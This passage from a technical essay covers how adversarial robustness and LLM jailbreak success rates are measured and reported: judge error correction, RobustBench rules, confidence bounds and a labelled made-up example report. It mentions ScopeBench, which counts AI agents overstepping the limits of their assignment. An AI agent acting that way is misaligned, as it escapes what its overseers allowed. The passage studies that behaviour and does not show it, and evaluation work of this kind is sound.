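The Rogan–Gladen estimator, originally a method for correcting disease rates from imperfect medical tests, avoids this problem. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it from the two ways in which a reply can be flagged. With θ for the true rate, r for recall and f for the false positive rate (the share of harmless replies that the judge flags), the reported rate p should be

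p = rθ + f(1 − θ), so θ = (p − f) / (r − f).

For the weaker attack this gives (0.23 − 0.20) / (0.80 − 0.20) = 5%, which is the correct rate. The evaluator estimates r and f from replies that people have labelled, which *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) calls a calibration dataset.

*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) notes that the formula assumes a judge better than random guessing, with r greater than f. If they are equal, the formula divides by zero. If r is only slightly greater, the correction magnifies small errors. With r at 55% and f at 45%, an error of one percentage point in the reported rate shifts the corrected rate by ten points. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable and its confidence intervals can widen sharply when r and f are close. Having few labels also adds uncertainty.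 A recall of 80% estimated from 30 harmful replies has a 95% confidence interval from about 63% to 90%.

The values of r and f can also differ between models. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two systems with a true success rate of 50% and a judge that is 80% accurate on both. The reported rates are 46% and 60% because the judge makes different kinds of errors on each system. Those rates would result if r and f were 76% and 16% for the first system and 90% and 30% for the second. They also cite a published comparison in which a rule-based judge gave success rates of 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a ChatGPT judge gave 64% and 36%. An evaluator who compares models or attacks therefore needs labelled replies for each one.

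*Catching One in Five* (2026), which studied judges of customer transactions rather than jailbreaks, argues that a reported rate of 0% can't set an upper limit on the true rate without independent human labels. If those labels showed that a judge's recall was 20%, then no flags in 1,000 independent replies would put the true rate below about 1.5%. But if the judge never detects some kind of harm, the same result is compatible with any rate of that harm.

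The same paper warns that recall and the reported rate must refer to the same unit. For jailbreaks, an evaluator can't directly use a false positive rate measured per reply to correct a per-goal success rate, since a 1% false positive rate per reply can become 63% per goal over 100 attempts. The evaluator should either correct the per-attempt success rate or measure the judge's errors on whole goals.

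Some successes don't need a judge. *ScopeBench* (2026), which tests whether AI agents stay within the limits of their assignment, first counts the violations that a program can verify and uses a judge only for the remaining runs. Suppose the program verifies violations in 10% of runs, and the judge flags 20% of the rest. The verified rate is 10%, and the combined rate is 10% + 0.9 × 20% = 28%. If the judge's recall is 90% and its false positive rate is 15%, correcting for these errors lowers the share of violations among the remaining runs to 6.7% and the combined rate to 16%. *ScopeBench* presents the verified and combined rates as its main results and the corrected rate as a check on how much the judge's errors affect the combined rate. This order is sensible because only the verified rate doesn't depend on the judge.

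## How to report failed attacks

Most readers of a robustness figure never see the logs behind it, so they rely on the evaluator to report which attacks failed, under what limits, and how failures were counted in the total. Several research groups have published rules for this reporting, mostly to keep a weak attack from making a model look robust.

### The 2019 guidelines

Carlini and colleagues ask evaluators to present attack results as an upper bound on robustness. A stronger attack can then lower that bound without contradicting the evaluators' paper.

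The paper should state the norm, ε and what the attacker knows, because the bound applies only within those limits. If a paper claims robustness to ℓ2 changes of up to 1.5, only adversarial examples within that distance refute that claim. Examples under another norm may still show that the defence has little practical use.

A paper should report clean accuracy beside every robustness figure because a useless model can be hard to attack. A classifier that labels every picture "cat" never changes its answer, so every attack on it fails, but it is right only 10% of the time if there are ten equally common classes. For defences that refuse to classify suspicious inputs, the guidelines recommend a curve showing how much clean accuracy the model loses as it refuses more inputs.

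The guidelines also call for plotting accuracy against perturbation budget, increasing the budget until accuracy reaches zero. If accuracy levels off at 12% however large the budget, that is a sign of a faulty attack. Reporting accuracy only at a budget of 8/255 would not reveal this.

For an attack with no limit on ε, the informative result is the distance, not the success rate. Alternatively, the evaluator can count anything beyond a cut-off as a failure, but the paper must state the cut-off. Dong, Fu and colleagues do this in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness on Image Classification* (2020). When a minimum-norm attack returns a change larger than ε, they put the original image back, so an input that the model initially classified correctly counts as surviving.

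A report should list every attack, its settings and how the evaluator chose them. Carlini and colleagues prefer a short table of different, carefully tuned attacks to a long table of similar ones. In tests by Dong and colleagues on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, a defence that adds random noise kept 79.7% accuracy under NES, a gradient-free attack, while TRADES kept 66.7%. Under BIM, a gradient attack much like PGD, the noisy defence kept 23.5% and TRADES kept 56.8%. Reporting only the NES results would have made the noisy defence wrongly appear more robust than TRADES.

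Releasing the code and the trained model lets others check the result. Carlini and colleagues mention one team that spent five times as long rebuilding published defences as attacking them.

Finally, the result of a stronger attack should replace the old figure. If a paper claimed 99% and a later attack reduced that to 80%, new papers should cite 80%. Otherwise a new defence with a well-tested 85% would look worse than one whose 99% claim has already been disproved.

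### How a public leaderboard applies the rules

RobustBench runs the same test on every model on a leaderboard and lists clean accuracy next to robust accuracy. Croce and colleagues, who run it, apply AutoAttack's four attacks in sequence, each only to inputs that the earlier ones failed to break. This gives the worst case for each input without wasting computation on images already broken. They run the test themselves instead of accepting the submitted figure. A submission needs a public paper and the trained model. They may temporarily list a model they haven't received, but they mark the result as unverified and can remove it later.

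Some models suit the suite badly, and the leaderboard excludes three kinds of them:

- models whose gradients are generally zero, which defeat the gradient-based attacks
- models that use randomness when classifying, which make both the gradients and the answers vary
- models that solve an optimisation problem for each input, which make gradients very expensive or difficult to compute

Croce and colleagues keep all three exclusions in their documentation for version 1.1.1 of the software. They argue that such defences, except those that come with proofs, often hinder gradient attacks without making the model much more robust. The leaderboard's organisers acknowledge that the exclusions may bias it. A model's absence from the leaderboard is not evidence that the model is weak.

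AutoAttack prints a warning if the gradient-free Square Attack lowers robust accuracy by more than 0.2 percentage points after the gradient-based attacks finish. On Xiao and colleagues' model, Square Attack lowered robust accuracy by more than ten points. Croce and colleagues then ran Square Attack from 30 random starts instead of one, and robust accuracy fell from 18.50% to 7.40%.

The leaderboard shows both numbers, one as the AutoAttack result and the other as the "best known" robust accuracy. Anyone can submit a lower result from another attack, even if the difference is tiny. On the leaderboard for the CIFAR-100 dataset, RobustBench credits an outside attack with lowering the top model's robust accuracy from 42.67% to 42.66%, a difference of one image in 10,000.

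The test is not perfectly uniform. Seven CIFAR-10 entries have a note saying that they use an ε of 0.031 instead of the slightly larger 8/255, which can only help them, though probably very little. For many older entries, including the model of Mądry and colleagues, RobustBench lists the reliability warning as unknown.

### A model report for 1,000 inputs

The following made-up report covers 1,000 randomly chosen CIFAR-10 test images and ℓ∞ changes of up to 8/255. It starts with the outcomes:

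| Outcome | Inputs |
|---|---|
| Misclassified before any attack | 80 |
| Adversarial example found and rechecked | 320 |
| Completed failure: every search finished and found nothing | 590 |
| Unfinished: nothing found, and at least one search broke off | 10 |
| Total | 1,000 |

Next come the attacks, in the order in which the evaluator ran them. Computation is in passes through the model, with each gradient step counting as two:

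| Attack | Settings | Inputs attacked | Newly broken | Passes per survivor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | 100 steps, one start | 920 | 270 | 200 |
| Auto-PGD, targeted | 100 steps for each of nine wrong classes | 650 | 45 | 1,800 |
| Square Attack | 5,000 queries | 605 | 1 | 5,000 |
| Attack designed for this defence | 100 steps, 20 starts | 604 | 4 | 4,000 |

Each completed failure therefore represents 11,000 passes. The ten unfinished runs ran out of memory during the last attack. The column of newly broken inputs shows that the last attack broke four. If it had broken 100, readers should have expected further attacks to break more.

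The percentages follow from the counts:

| Figure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 920/1,000 | 92.0% |
| Measured robust accuracy, unfinished runs counted as survived | 600/1,000 | 60.0% |
| The same, unfinished runs counted as broken | 590/1,000 | 59.0% |
| Attack success rate over initially correct inputs | 320/920 | 34.8% |
| Certified accuracy | No proofs attempted | Unknown |

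The evaluator should also publish a file with one line per input, giving the outcome and the attack that caused it. Readers can then combine the results with those of a later attack or calculate a different percentage. Chouldechova and colleagues found that jailbreak papers often define success rates ambiguously and leave the calculation out of their code. They had to run new experiments because the existing logs were not detailed enough to reanalyse. Reports on language models should also include the judge's error rates for each model and attack.

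#### Rewriting "the model is 60% robust"

A paper might summarise these results as "the model is 60% robust". That sentence leaves out the limits and presents an upper bound as a measurement. A reader might also think that each attack has a 40% chance of success, when the same 320 images fail every time and the attacks have found nothing on 600 others. The evidence supports this version:

> On 1,000 random CIFAR-10 test images, with ℓ∞ changes of up to 8/255, robust accuracy is at most 60%. Four attacks found no adversarial example for 600 of the 920 images that the model initially classified correctly. For ten of those 600, one search did not finish.

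An abstract has less room, but "robust accuracy of at most 60% (CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 8/255, four attacks)" is only a few words longer than the original.

### Sampling uncertainty and search uncertainty

The 60% is uncertain for two unrelated reasons. Another 1,000 images might have given a different result, and a better search might have found adversarial examples for more of these images.

Statistics can handle the choice of images. If p is the measured share and n the number of images, an approximate 95% confidence interval is

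p ± 1.96 · √(p(1 − p) / n).

If 600 of 1,000 images survive, this gives 60% ± 3.0 points. The interval estimates the share of images that would survive the same attacks if the evaluator ran them on the whole population the sample came from.

The formula breaks down when an attack never succeeds, because it then gives an interval of zero width. A different calculation works there. If each of n independent trials succeeds with probability q, the chance that all of them fail is (1 − q)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives

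q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

An attack that breaks none of 1,000 randomly chosen images could still have a success rate of up to about 0.3%, at 95% confidence. This limit assumes that the trials are independent. Twenty restarts on each of 50 images also make 1,000 runs, but restarts on the same image tend to fail together. If every run fails, the sample size for estimating the share of images that the attack can break is 50, and the upper limit is about 6%.

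Neither calculation accounts for adversarial examples that the search can't find. If a model's gradients are zero everywhere, PGD will fail on all 1,000 images, and the rule will correctly put PGD's success rate below 0.3%, even if every image has an adversarial example. Chouldechova and colleagues make the same distinction for language models, noting that confidence intervals account for sampling variation but not for bias or systematic mismeasurement.

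The upper end of the interval is still useful. True robust accuracy can't exceed the share that survives the attacks, so 63% is a reasonable upper limit for the population as well. The lower end is not a lower limit on true robust accuracy, which could be far below 57%.

A demonstration in the documentation by Croce and colleagues shows uncertainty from both the attack's search and the choice of images. On 50 CIFAR-10 images, a model kept 58% accuracy under PGD and 52% under two forms of Auto-PGD. The images were the same, so the six-point drop comes from the better search. On the full test set, the same model has 59.53% accuracy under all of AutoAttack. A stronger attack suite can't explain higher accuracy, so this difference must come from the choice of images. With 26 of the 50 images surviving, the 95% interval for accuracy is 38% to 66%.

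Search uncertainty also affects comparisons. If model A has a measured robust accuracy of 60% and model B has 50%, B's true value is at most 50%, but A's could be 40%. Showing that A is more robust on the test images requires a proof that its robust accuracy is above 50%. One entry on RobustBench has a proven lower bound of this kind. Its measured robust accuracy is 32.64% and its certified accuracy is 32.24%, so the search can have missed adversarial examples for at most 0.4% of the images. The model is near the bottom of the CIFAR-10 leaderboard, but it is certainly more robust on the test images than the seven entries below it, which all have measured values under 30%. The order of the models above it has no comparable guarantee.

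Scionis and colleagues propose rejecting a new defence after 4,000 passes per image if its robustness curve is already below an established defence's curve after 12,000. More passes can only lower the new curve, so the rule saves computation and is correct for their attacks. It doesn't prove that the new defence is weaker, because an attack outside their pool might lower the established defence's curve even further.

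### One standard budget or a whole curve

Most leaderboards rank all models at the same ε, which prevents evaluators from choosing the value at which their own model looks best and makes results from different papers comparable. Croce and colleagues use values of ε already common in the literature.

Critics object that the ranking can depend on the budget. Scionis and colleagues ranked 20 CIFAR-10 defences with AutoAttack at ten ℓ2 budgets, and 17 of them moved by at least five places. On ImageNet, all ten models moved by at least two places under ℓ∞. The ranking can also depend on the norm, since the CIFAR-10 model that came first under ℓ∞ was in the bottom half under ℓ0, ℓ1 and ℓ2.

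An alternative is to score each model on its whole robustness curve. For each input, the largest distance that any model in the comparison achieved becomes part of a "defence frontier". A model's score is the area under its robustness curve divided by the area under the frontier. For example, two ImageNet models have robust accuracies of 53.9% and 45.2% at the standard ℓ∞ budget of 4/255, but they score 75.0% and 74.1% over the whole curve.

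That pair is the only one that Scionis and colleagues saw swap ranks at an ℓ∞ budget larger than the standard one. Most of the reordering under ℓ∞ therefore presumably happens at smaller budgets, where clean accuracy has more influence on the ranking. The whole-curve score is also partly arbitrary, since adding a new model to the comparison can move the frontier and change every other score. Like any average, it hides whether a model does well against small changes or large ones.

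Dong and colleagues recommend a second curve, of accuracy against the number of steps or queries. They consider a defence whose accuracy falls to zero after 100 steps more resistant than one whose accuracy falls to zero after ten. The difference matters if the attacker can make only a few queries. Otherwise both models have a robust accuracy of zero, and the curve is mainly useful for checking whether the attack had stopped making progress.

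Publishing the curve with the standard budget marked on it satisfies both sides, though they still disagree about which number should decide the ranking. For a system with a known threat, it should be the accuracy at the budget a real attacker would have. Research benchmarks have no such attacker, so a shared convention is reasonable as long as nobody treats a small lead at one ε as general superiority.

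### A fixed suite or adapted attacks

Another argument for a fixed suite is that it makes results comparable, because every model is tested with the same effort and anyone can repeat the test. Adapted attacks take a lot of time, and their results depend on the skill and persistence of whoever designs them. Croce and colleagues point to RobustML, an earlier website that relied entirely on evaluations from volunteers, who did not submit them often enough to keep it up to date.

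Carlini and colleagues consider tests without adapted attacks to be "of very limited utility". Researchers tuned the existing attacks on existing defences, so the default settings may well fail on a new one. The RobustBench leaderboards contain some evidence for this. Each row below shows a defence that someone built by adding a component to an already robust model. MeanSparse suppresses small variations in a network's internal signals, and the Neural ODE block passes them through a differential equation. All values are robust accuracies in per cent:

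| Defence | Original model, best known | With the addition, AutoAttack | With the addition, best known | AutoAttack warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse, CIFAR-10, larger model | 73.71 | 75.28 | 73.10 | No |
| MeanSparse, CIFAR-10, smaller model | 71.07 | 72.08 | 68.94 | No |
| MeanSparse, CIFAR-100 | 42.66 | 44.78 | 42.25 | No |
| Neural ODE block, CIFAR-10 | 66.56 | 71.28 | 64.20 | Yes |

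Under AutoAttack, all four defences seem to improve robustness. The lower figures for MeanSparse come from Auto-PGD with BPDA's substitute gradients. For the Neural ODE block, the evaluators also tried adversarial examples they had made for the original model. Under these attacks, all four defences are less robust than the models they were meant to improve. The automatic warning appeared only for the Neural ODE block.

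The comparison is uneven because the original models were not attacked with as much effort. The larger MeanSparse model trails its original by only 0.61 points, and attacking the original with similar effort might put the MeanSparse model ahead. But the claimed gain of 1.57 points no longer has any support.

Additional attacks made much less difference to ordinary networks. For eleven adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models without unusual components, RobustBench lists a result lower than AutoAttack's from the original evaluation, which added another general-purpose attack. The largest reduction was 0.13 points. A fixed suite therefore seems adequate for comparing different ways of training the same kind of network. When a defence changes how the network computes its answer, the report also needs an attack designed for that change. Its result belongs in a separate column so that readers can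 compare models under equal effort.
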